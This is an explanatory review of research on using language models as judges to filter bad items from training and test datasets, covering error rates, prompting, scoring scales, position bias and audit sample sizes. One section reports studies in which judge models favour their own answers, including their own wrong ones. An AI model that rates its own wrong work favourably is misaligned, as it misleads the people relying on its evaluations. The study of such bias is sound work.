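Other recent judges catch most bad items. The proof-checking methods in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) found about 90% of the errors in proofs of competition problems, although the simpler one did considerably worse on long research papers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official solutions. It wrongly approved 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. Since people had marked 28% of the answers as incorrect, the judge's recall on bad items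 was about 97% and its false-alarm rate was 15%. It was too strict, often because it rejected correct answers that left out detail.

Error counts can mislead because they depend on how many good and bad items the test contains. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) calls GPT-5.4 "mildly strict" because it wrongly rejected about 1.3 items for every one it wrongly approved. But experts had passed about 68% of the items, so it had about twice as many chances to reject a good item as to approve a bad one. After adjusting for that, GPT-5.4 was about 1.6 times as likely to approve a given bad item as to reject a given good one. The Claude and Gemini judges in the same test made more than three wrong rejections for every wrong approval and were strict even after this adjustment.

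These same families were lenient elsewhere. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers about 6 percentage points higher than human experts did, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 3 points higher, and GPT-5.4 about 1 point lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the judges in the legal test, so a developer who found it strict on legal research and then used it to filter answers about Arabic culture would wrongly expect it to be strict on those too.

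## How should a judge be asked if the aim is to find bad items?

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the invalid feedback on student programs than other judges did, but this may have been only because its cut-off was stricter. A new prompt can also make a judge stricter, but a user with access to the judge's scores could do the same by raising the cut-off. A better prompt would help the judge find more bad items at the same false-alarm rate.

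Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, measures the two effects separately. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here, H is recall on bad items, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between good and bad items as the judge perceives them, in units of noise. The criterion c is the cut-off, and a higher value means the judge is more reluctant to flag an item. Gemini catches 53.5% of bad items with 16.2% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.07 and a c of 0.45. A judge that catches 25% of bad items with 4% false alarms has almost the same d′, 1.08, but a c of 1.21.

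Prompts that push a model towards one answer mostly move its cut-off for giving that answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models' judgements of texts under such prompts. In the 14 comparisons where the answers were not already nearly all the same, the cut-off shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. One way to push a model is to state how common an answer should be. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer multiplies its odds of giving that answer by 16. Models without instruction training multiplied theirs by 1.2 to 4. Telling a judge that most items are bad may therefore make it stricter, but how much is hard to predict.

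*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends that the user ask the judge for a graded verdict and then choose the cut-off. Each grade is a possible cut-off, so the user can see the whole trade-off between recall and false alarms instead of one arbitrary point on it. The area under the resulting curve equals the chance that a random good item outscores a random bad one. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes this area as a measure of sensitivity that assumes no particular distribution.

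### Asking which answer is worse

Pairwise judges normally say which of two answers is better. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, tested the opposite question, a method they call goal-reversed prompting. It works as follows:

1. The judge sees a question and two answers, A and B, and says which answer is worse.
2. The user inverts the choice. If the judge names A, the user records a preference for B.
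3. The user swaps the two answers and asks again.
4. The judge scores a point only if both runs favour the answer that the reference label prefers. Ties and verdicts that depend on the order count as errors.

The reversed prompt differs from the ordinary one only in the word "better" and the meaning of the verdict labels, so reversal takes no extra calls. Song and colleagues tested it with three models from 2024 on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better. Their main prompt also told the judge to write its own answer first and compare both candidates with it. The table shows the results on 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, and the gains on 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

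| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer | Gain | Gain on Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% | 4.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% | 2.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% | 6.0 points | 1.9 points |

All six changes are gains, but some are tiny; 0.7 points is two pairs. Song and colleagues report that stronger judges gain more and that gains concentrate in mathematics and reasoning, but their figures don't support either pattern. Gemini gained least on the first set but most on the second, and GPT-4o gained most on knowledge questions and did slightly worse on mathematics.

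Some of the gain comes from order effects. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge picks the right answer in both orders on 60, picks the wrong one in both on 10, and changes its answer with the order on 30. It is right in 75% of single calls. Now suppose a new prompt makes it give the same answer in both orders on ten of those 30 pairs, but it chooses that answer at random, so it is right on five and wrong on five. The strict score rises from 60% to 65%, as large a gain as most of those in the table, yet the judge is still right in 75% of single calls. Song and colleagues found that reversal tended to make verdicts more consistent across orders, and say this explains part of the improvement, but they did not measure how much.

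Extra reasoning is a less likely explanation, because the three judges still gained 4.3 to 4.8 points with a bare prompt that asked for no reasoning and gave no procedure. But the team did not limit output length, so the word "worse" may have led the judges to write more about each answer's faults.

### Why equivalent questions get different answers

A language model may contradict itself when asked which of two answers is better and then which is worse. If one answer is better, the other must be worse, but the model's verdict depends on the exact wording of the prompt, and its training doesn't guarantee that the two verdicts will agree. A judge with a habit of naming the first answer, for example, will name it both when asked for the better answer and when asked for the worse one.

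Song and colleagues suggest two reasons why the reversed question might also be easier. The first, discussed earlier, is that a single clear flaw is enough to reject an answer. The second is that models trained to be agreeable may be too ready to endorse a weak answer, and asking for the worse one counteracts that tendency. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Older models often failed to reverse their verdicts when the question was reversed. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had ten models compare summaries for coherence and then asked the reversed question. Depending on the model, the two verdicts were consistent on 49% to 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for random answers. Having the models reason before the verdict raised this share for five of them and lowered it for the other five, in one case from 84% to 40%.

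Asking for the wrong answer instead of the right one can also make a model less accurate. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) gave seven models two-option questions and asked them to pick either the correct or the incorrect option. On all four datasets, every model was more accurate at picking the correct option, and the small models often scored below chance at picking the incorrect one. Balepur and colleagues suspect that training data contains many explanations of why an answer is right and far fewer of why one is wrong. The gap was smaller for larger models, which fits the later gains on JudgeBench, although answering a question is a different task from judging two full answers.

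A model can also change its verdict when it gets the same prompt twice. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore measures the effect of wording as the difference between a judge's agreement with itself across two prompts and its agreement when one prompt is repeated. In a similar comparison by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer on 95% to 98% of questions when they repeated the ordinary prompt, but its choices of the correct and the incorrect option were compatible on only 72% to 87%.

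The main limitation of goal-reversed prompting for data cleaning is that it finds the worse item of a pair, which may not be bad. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges often picked a winner between answers they had scored nearly equally, and that many of these choices changed on repetition. A filter that deleted every loser would discard many good answers. The JudgeBench gains also don't show that judges are better at finding the worst item than the best, because with two items these are the same task. A more relevant test would present one item at a time, ask either "is this answer bad?" or "is this answer good?", and compare d′ for the two questions.

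### Which scale to use

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on every scale. They used the intraclass correlation to compare the models' average score for each item with the students' average. This correlation is 1 only if the scores themselves match, not just their order.

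| Scale | Agreement on all items | Summaries | Open-ended answers | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.928 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a 0-to-5 scale works best overall. But with 150 items, the standard error of a correlation this high is about 0.02, so its lead over 0 to 100 could easily be luck. The 0-to-10 scale did worst overall but best on open-ended answers, which are closest to what many training-data filters judge. That comparison rests on only 25 items. The students used the same scales as the models, and the men among them agreed with one another less on 0 to 10 (0.84) than on 0 to 5 (0.90), so the human scores may explain some of the 0-to-10 scale's weakness.

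The study doesn't show which scale is best for finding bad items, because it measures agreement. A judge that scores every item one point too high has lower agreement but separates good items from bad ones just as well, and a user can correct for the error by raising the cut-off one point.

For filtering, it matters more that scores don't convert reliably from one scale to another. Even after rescaling, agreement between a model's scores for open-ended answers on different scales averaged only 0.74, and was 0.48 for Mistral 7B. A cut-off of 3 out of 5 may therefore delete different items than a cut-off of 60 out of 100, so anyone who changes the scale has to choose the cut-off again.

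### The average score instead of the most likely one

A user can take the probability-weighted average described earlier instead of a judge's single most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods with four judges on two sets of answer pairs. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, when judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation, averaging raised accuracy from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B.

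Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and on those pairs the average picked the right answer 69% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties should add 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 7 percentage points, which matches the observed gain. The average thus tells answers apart better because it recovers distinctions that rounding hides. A finer scale was a poor substitute for averaging, since with 99 possible scores, Llama's most likely scores still tied on 24% of pairs, and GPT-4o's ties rose slightly.

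The probabilities can also show when a judge has doubts about an item. Suppose it gives one answer a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 2, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8. Both average 7.4, and the first has the higher most likely score. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty from the average, based on how far the possible scores fall below it. This lowers the first answer to 5.7 and the second to 7.1. The method seems well suited to finding bad items, but it raised accuracy on RewardBench by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. The study measured how often the judge chose the preferred answer of two, not its recall on bad items.

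Asking for a brief explanation before the score often made judges less accurate. When Wang and colleagues used the average score, weighted by the judge's probabilities, judges that scored answers were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. An explanation commits the judge to one line of argument, so its probabilities cluster around a single score. The models tested were not trained to reason at length, so this result may not apply to newer ones.

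Averaging also helps with order effects in direct comparisons. When Llama could choose A, B or a tie, combining its separate verdicts from each order gave 57% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging its probabilities across both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73%. Averaging helps less with some judges because they are highly confident in both of their contradictory verdicts. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, about three quarters of the verdicts that changed with the order came with over 95% confidence in both orders.

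Both kinds of averaging require the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in a reliable form. Averaging several sampled scores is a slower alternative.

### Ranking a whole list

A judge can rank many items in one call, but the order in which it sees them can determine which one it ranks last. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) generated sets of five texts meant to differ in how funny or persuasive they were. In a preliminary test, two models ranked the texts in each set, which were shown in random order. The table gives the share of sets in which the judge ranked the first text it saw lowest. Without order bias, that share would be 0.20.

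| Quality ranked | Other quality | Sets | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | not specified | 75 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Persuasiveness | not specified | 75 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Humour | varied at random | 75 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Persuasiveness | varied at random | 75 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Humour | held constant | 375 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Persuasiveness | held constant | 375 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

A filter that used Qwen's ranking to delete the least funny text would, in the worst case, delete whichever text came first nearly three quarters of the time. But five of the twelve figures are below 0.20, so the bias isn't universal. The judges wrote their rankings from lowest to highest, and they may simply have started with the first text they saw. If so, asking for the highest first would move that text to the top, and a measured difference between the two ends of a ranking could depend on which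 end the judge writes first.

Labroo and colleagues switched to comparing items in pairs, in both orders. Ranking several shuffled copies of each list and averaging the positions would also reduce position bias. The extra work may be worthwhile with a strong judge, because GPT-4o's direct rankings were the most accurate of the listwise methods that Wang and colleagues tested, even though they showed the most position bias.

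### Letting one failure reject an item

A judge that rates several qualities needs a rule for combining the ratings. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) give the example of an answer that reasons that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup, that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, and that the capital of the host country is therefore Dubai. If a judge rates this answer 9 each for logic, clarity and relevance but 1 for factual accuracy, its average is 7. A filter that requires an average of at least 5 would keep the answer, while one that requires at least 5 on every criterion would reject it.

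Which rule finds more bad items depends on how their faults are distributed. Suppose there are four criteria, the noise in each rating is 1, and the errors are independent. The table shows recall on bad items when we set the cut-offs so that each rule rejects 10% of good items.

| How bad items differ from good ones | Average of the criteria | One failure rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points lower on one criterion | 59% | 87% |
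| 0.75 points lower on all four | 59% | 39% |

Averaging scores dilutes a single serious fault but lets many small ones add up. Changing the rule for combining scores can therefore make judges better or worse at telling good items from bad, and it also moves the effective cut-off. If each of four criteria independently rejects 10% of good items, a rule that rejects any failure will discard 34% of them. The veto limits this problem by requiring objections from four of the fourteen judges.

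Zhang and colleagues tested how much the decision rule matters when the judge and the candidate answers are held fixed. Four versions of a small model answered 500 school mathematics problems and 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, picked one answer per question. They compared its choice with the first answer, the majority answer and a rule that requires evidence.

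For HotpotQA, that rule keeps the majority answer by default. The judge's choice replaces it only if that choice appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer does not. If neither appears, the rule can use a separately derived answer that does. The last column shows a test on 30 new questions, run after the team had finalized the rule.

| Method | Mathematics | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, new questions |
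|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge's choice | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Evidence rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On the 30 new questions, the rule used the majority answer 22 times, the judge's choice four times and the separate answer four times. It corrected two wrong majority answers and replaced no correct ones. These results are encouraging but weak. The rule got eight of the 30 right and the judge three, but none of the rule's leads over the judge is statistically significant at the 5% level.

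The rule also adds a document check and an extra answer, so it changes more than how the pipeline uses the judge. On the mathematics problems, it ignores the judge's preference and returns a separately calculated answer, or the majority answer if that fails, so the gain there is not evidence of how to use a judge's scores.

The same study tried a version of the single-failure rule in training. The reward was the average of seven criterion scores, but if logic or factual accuracy scored below 0.5, the lower of those two scores replaced the average. The resulting model did no better than one trained without these criteria, but the study did not compare the rule with a plain average of the same seven scores.

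A filter could use the same evidence requirement, deleting an item only when a separate check confirms the judge's objection. Unlike a single-failure rule, this would lose fewer good items but keep more bad ones. A check that looks for exact wording, as the original did, would also fail correct answers that paraphrase their source.

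## How clean does a judge leave a dataset, and how can that be checked?

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are bad, and a judge flags 70% of the bad examples and 10% of the good ones. Deleting everything it flags removes 700 bad examples and 900 good ones. Of the 8,400 that remain, 300 are bad, so the bad share falls from 10% to 3.6%. More than half of the deleted examples were good, though they made up only a tenth of all the good examples in the dataset.

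The effect is simplest to write in odds, meaning the number of bad items per good item:

odds after = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

Here r is recall on bad items and f is the false-alarm rate. With these rates the multiplier is 0.3/0.9, so the filter cuts the odds that an item is bad to a third of their original value, however common bad items are. The number of good items it discards for each bad one it removes depends on how common bad items are.

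| Bad share before | Bad examples deleted | Good examples deleted | Good lost per bad removed | Bad share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 990 | 14.1 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 350 | 950 | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 700 | 900 | 1.3 | 3.6% |
| 30% | 2,100 | 700 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 3,500 | 500 | 0.1 | 25% |

If less than 12.5% of the data is bad, this judge deletes more good examples than bad ones. At a bad share of 10%, deletion is still worthwhile if one bad example does more than 1.3 times as much harm as one good example does good, but at 1% it would have to do 14 times as much. Only training experiments can show how much harm bad examples do. When much of the data is bad, the judge deletes few good examples for each bad one but leaves many bad ones in the dataset.

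A second filter over the remaining examples would cut the odds to a ninth if the two filters' errors were independent. The errors are probably correlated, because judges tend to miss the same items, as the fourteen judges of programming feedback did.

### Filters that people have checked

In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) used a judge to clean test questions for search systems. GPT-5 Nano split company filings, US laws and patents into single facts and rejected any that were incomplete, trivial or not really factual. GPT-5 then wrote questions from the surviving facts, and GPT-5 Nano rejected every question that failed any of five checks, such as whether it gave away its own answer. Eight researchers judged 240 facts and 240 questions by the same criteria. Half of each set had passed the filter.

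| | Facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad and deleted | 69 | 61 |
| Good but deleted | 51 | 59 |
| Bad but kept | 8 | 12 |
| Good and kept | 112 | 108 |
| Recall on bad items | 89.6% | 83.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 31% | 35% |
| Precision on bad items | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| Bad share before, in the sample | 32% | 30% |
| Bad share after | 6.7% | 10% |

Sampling equal numbers of passes and failures affects some of these figures, but not precision or the bad share after filtering, which each come from only one half of the sample. Recall, the false-alarm rate and the bad share before filtering combine both halves, so they are right only if the filter passes half of its input. It passed about 57% of the facts from these three sources. Reweighting the sample to match gives a bad share of 29% before filtering, recall of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. The correction is small here, but it would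 be large for a filter that passes 95% of its input.

Cho and Lee emphasise that bad items the filter had kept made up only 4.2% of all items (20 of 480), but that total includes the 240 items the filter had rejected. Someone who uses the filtered dataset will care about the share of bad items among those kept, which is 20 of 240, or 8.3%. Even that share is uncertain, since 12 bad questions among 120 are compatible with a true share of about 6% to 17%.

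Cho and Lee accept losing good questions because a flawed one would damage their test. The lost questions were also cheap to replace, since the pipeline produced 2,418 questions for $660 in model fees. A filter this strict would be harder to justify for examples that experts wrote by hand.

The second filter, from *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026), cleaned question-and-answer pairs about two technical manuals. Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair from 1 to 10 based on its accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the team deleted every pair that scored below 10. This shrank one set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. Human annotators examined 100 of the original pairs and found 24 that were vague, incomplete or missing context. The filter had removed 17 of these 24 (about 71%), so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. The other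 seven had scored 10, the top of the scale, so a stricter cut-off could not have caught them.

Bhushan and colleagues don't report the filter's precision, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The annotators rejected 18% of the sampled pairs from the first manual and 30% from the second. If those rates apply to the full sets, about 760 of the 2,694 pairs were ill-formed, and the filter removed about 540 of them. Since it deleted 827 pairs, about 290 of the deleted pairs were good. That gives a precision of about 65% and a false-alarm rate of about 15%. About 12% of the kept pairs would still be ill-formed, down from 28% before filtering.

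Both teams were cleaning test data, and more than a quarter of it was bad in each case. When bad items are that common, a judge's deletions are more likely to be correct. Neither result shows how the same judge would affect a dataset with 2% bad items.

### Looking for errors in benchmarks

Rarer errors are a harder test for a judge. An early example is MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that developers long used to compare language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject. More than 9% of the rechecked questions, and 57% of those in virology, contained an error, such as a wrong answer key or two correct options. The team estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the full collection contained errors.

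The team then asked four models of the time to label each question "ok" or "not ok". Without outside material, the best recall on bad questions was 49%. Claude 3 Opus reached 84% when each question came with five paragraphs retrieved from the web. However, its F1 was only 0.28, implying a precision of about 17%. It flagged roughly five good questions for every bad one. If 9% of questions were bad, deleting everything it flagged would have cut that to under 3%, at the cost of about four in ten good questions. (These are rough figures because the published scores appear to be averages over subjects.)

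Newer models do better when they reason before answering, but many still miss about half the errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested them on 56 English financial documents containing 198 errors. Reasoning raised the F1 of Qwen3-14B from 0.24 to 0.45, but recall generally stayed below 50%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in research papers. A purpose-built reviewing tool found 47% of the surface errors in mathematics, and a plain prompt found 46%. The tool's advantage was larger, at 10 to 18 points, on errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. Both tasks require a model to locate each error in a long document, which is harder than rejecting a short, flawed example, so the results are most relevant to filters for long documents.

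Another way to find suspicious questions, without reading them, is to look at which models answered each one correctly, as Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) did in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. On a sound question, models that do well overall should do better than models that do badly. If the pattern is reversed, the answer key may be wrong. Experts checked the questions this method ranked most suspicious in nine benchmarks and found that up to 84% were flawed.

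That figure is the best result and covers only the top of the list of suspects. It can't be compared directly with the 17% for Claude 3 Opus, which had to flag a large part of the collection to reach its recall. The new method was also tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which 88 of 997 were known to be invalid. There too it found fewer errors further down its list, and no single statistic found them all. The method needs an answer key and results from many models, so it can't be used on most free text. But for training questions with known answers, it provides a second check whose mistakes have little to do with how a judge reads.

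### Errors that do not average out

The number of bad examples left in a dataset doesn't show whether they share the same error. Suppose half of the 1,000 bad examples above contain careless slips and the other half repeat one misconception. If the judge catches 95% of the slips but only 45% of the examples with the misconception, its overall recall is still 70%. Deleting what it catches leaves 25 slips and 275 examples of the misconception. The dataset has fewer errors, but over 90% of those left are the same one. Rating each example ten times and averaging the scores wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake each time.

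This is a particular risk when one model both writes and judges the data. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, on questions with checkable answers. When a judge preferred its own answer, that answer was often correct. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU.

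The two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong when a weaker rival is right. The second matters more for a filter, which needs to catch the cases where the writer went wrong. Stronger models also favoured their own wrong answers more than weaker models did, at least in mathematics and factual questions. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias. The study had judges compare pairs of answers, but Krumdick and colleagues found that judges grading single answers were also more lenient towards their own mistakes.

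Preferences can also distort a dataset when nothing in it is wrong. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on answers of equal quality. Their procedure was as follows:

1. All 20 models answered the same 100 prompts.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.
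3. Each model compared its own answers with equal answers from other models, in both orders. The team recorded how often it chose its own both times.
4. The team subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, compared with a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points in its own favor. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored itself by 23 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 23-point bias against itself, choosing its own answer 19% of the time compared with a baseline of 42%. Seventeen of the 20 models had a statistically significant bias, and nine of those were biased against themselves. Some models would therefore delete too much of their own writing rather than too little, so "don't let a model judge its own work" is too simple a rule.

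The baseline probably doesn't remove all of a judge's general liking for a particular style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. It averages over answers by many models, whereas a judge's own answers tend to share one style, so a judge that likes and writes bulleted lists would still appear to favour itself. The comparison also relies on two other judges to establish "equal quality", and their scores had a rank correlation of just 0.66. These problems weaken the claim that models favour their own work as such. They matter less to someone cleaning data, who will end up with too much of one style whether the judge recognises its own writing or just likes how it reads.

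When the more biased judges compared answers on each of five qualities and the majority of those verdicts decided the winner, their bias fell by 31.5% on average. A judge from another model family may also help if it doesn't share the mistakes of the model that wrote the answers. Checking whether it does requires examples that people have labelled.

### A test to run before deleting anything

Reading some of the flagged examples to see whether they deserve deletion measures the judge's precision, but not how many bad examples it kept. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract measurements of crystals from research papers, then applied a set of checks that stopped 402 of the 816 extracted values. Even so, 30 of the 112 accepted values that they compared with a hand-made reference were defective. Simple additional rules, mainly about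 which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of those 30.

A better test starts with a random sample of the whole dataset, taken before any deletion. People label every item in the sample without seeing the judge's verdict. The user then calculates recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of bad items among those the judge would keep. If the user tries several cut-offs, the final figures should come from labelled items that were not used to choose the cut-off.

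The sample must be large enough to contain plenty of bad items, because recall depends only on those. For a 95% margin of error m, the number needed is

number of bad items = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

The user doesn't know r in advance, so it is safest to assume 0.5, the value that requires the most bad items. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the user needs about 96 of them. If 10% of the dataset is bad, a random sample needs about 960 items to contain that many.

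| Bad share | Items to label for a margin of 10 points | Items to label for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 7,680 |
| 10% | 960 | 3,840 |
| 30% | 320 | 1,280 |

Smaller audits can still estimate how much of a dataset is bad. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a review of Icelandic test sets, people checked 250 random rows from each large set. If 10% of the rows are bad, a sample of that size measures the bad share to within about 4 percentage points. But it would contain only about 25 bad rows, so it would measure a judge's recall only to within about 20 points.

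Labelling 960 items can be expensive. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), experts took about 24 minutes to check each machine-learning or finance problem, and at that rate 960 items would take 384 hours. Short, simple examples would take far less time. The experts checked a random 10% of the problems and a separate sample where a strong model's answer differed from the answer key, since such disagreement often means that the key is wrong. This kind of targeted sample is a good way to find bad items to fix, but the user shouldn't combine it with the random sample when calculating recall.

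Labelling equal numbers of flagged and kept items, as Cho and Lee did, doesn't reduce the labelling needed to measure recall either. In the example of 10,000 items, 480 labels on each side would give a margin of 10.0 points, compared with 9.2 for a simple random sample of 960. The equal split measures precision more accurately, but the main uncertainty is how many of the 8,400 kept items are bad, and the equal split labels fewer of them.

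Annotators' mistakes can still make the judge's recall look much too low, because when bad items are rare, many items labelled bad are really good. A second person can remove most of this distortion by rechecking every item labelled bad, again without seeing the judge's verdict.

When bad items are too rare to find by random sampling, the user can plant some. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to find mistakes in published AI papers. To measure the model's precision, the researchers examined all 316 problems it had flagged in 60 papers. To measure recall, they inserted errors into other papers and counted how many the model found. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and they are unlikely to reproduce a misconception that the writer and the judge share.

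The same labelled sample can show how the judge performs at both ends of its ranking. With 960 items, the lowest-rated and highest-rated tenths contain 96 each, enough to measure the share of bad items in either to within 10 percentage points. If the annotators also mark which items are excellent, the user can check whether the top tenth contains more of them than the middle does. The top is worth checking even if the user plans to delete only from the bottom, because extreme values can be errors. In a simulation by Manoj and colleagues, 89% of the twenty largest values in the uncleaned data were wrong. Those values were measurements, not a judge's scores, but a reward model's highest scores can also go to wrong answers when wrong answers vary more in score than right ones.

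A judge with an acceptable overall false-alarm rate can also delete much of the good text of one kind. Suppose that 900 of the 9,000 good examples are in a regional dialect, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of these but fewer than 7% of the others. The overall false-alarm rate is still 10%, but the dialect's share of the good data falls from 10% to under 7%. The user can compare deletion rates by language, topic, length and source across the whole dataset without labels. Labels are needed to tell whether a group loses more because it contains more bad examples or because the judge wrongly flags more of its good ones. A random sample of 960 would include about 86 good dialect examples, enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 40% from one of 7%, but too few bad dialect examples to measure recall for the dialect.

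Once the user knows the judge's error rates, its verdicts on the unlabelled items can help estimate how many bad items a dataset contains, using the kind of correction that Jain and colleagues applied to programming feedback. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that when bad items are rare, this estimate is much more sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate f than in recall r. In the example of 10,000 items, a user who believes the false-alarm rate is 12% when it is really 10% would estimate a bad share of 6.9% instead of 10%. Overestimating recall by two points would lower the estimate only to 9.7%.

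Shen and colleagues reduce such errors by estimating all three quantities together and limiting r and f to ranges that are plausible given the labelled sample. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

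## Does deleting low-rated examples improve fine-tuning more than keeping high-rated ones?

A cleaner dataset doesn't necessarily train a better model. Fine-tuning is the later stage of training that uses a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Deleting some of those examples may remove errors, but it may also leave the set without examples of some subjects or skills.

Deleting the worst 30% of a ranked dataset leaves exactly the same examples as keeping the best 70%. The two policies are therefore different cut-offs on one ranking, and the question is how far up the ranking it pays to cut. To find out, a researcher with one judge and 10,000 examples could fine-tune the same model on each of these sets:

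- all 10,000 examples
- the 9,000 left after deleting the lowest-rated tenth
- the 1,000 in the highest-rated tenth
- random sets of 9,000 and 1,000

Comparing the second and third sets shows which policy works better, and comparing them with the random sets shows whether the judge's ratings account for any improvement. A smaller set usually means fewer training steps, which can help or hurt regardless of what the examples contain.

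Each set needs several training runs, because chance differences between runs can be larger than the effect of a filter. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, trained Mistral 7B twice on the same 300,932 examples. The spread they report implies that the two models scored about 15 points apart on MMLU.

### Keeping the best: AlpaGasus

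*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for strict selection. The team started with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5, and the team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. On all four collections of test prompts, GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on the full set. It also preferred them to those of a model trained on 9,000 random examples. Three people compared answers to 160 prompts, and by majority vote they preferred the model trained on the selected examples on 63 prompts and the model trained on the full set on 33.

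The team also tried a cut-off of 4.0, which deletes roughly the lowest-rated quarter and keeps 39,000 examples. That model beat the full-data model on two of the four collections, showed no advantage on the other two, and did worse than the model trained on 9,000. With this judge and dataset, keeping the best examples worked better than deleting the worst. The team didn't test a random set of 39,000, so we can't tell how much the judge contributed at the looser cut-off. The scores were also coarse. About 30,000 examples scored at least 4.0 but below 4.5, so the scores couldn't be used to delete an amount between a quarter and four fifths of the data.

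The advantage of strict selection over the full set disappears on four benchmarks with fixed answers. The larger of two LLaMA models averaged 33.1 after training on the random examples, 33.8 on the selected ones and 34.0 on the full set, and the smaller model's scores ranked the same way. Training on the selected examples gave higher scores than the full set on three of the four benchmarks, by less than a point each, but scored about two points lower on MMLU, which covers many subjects.

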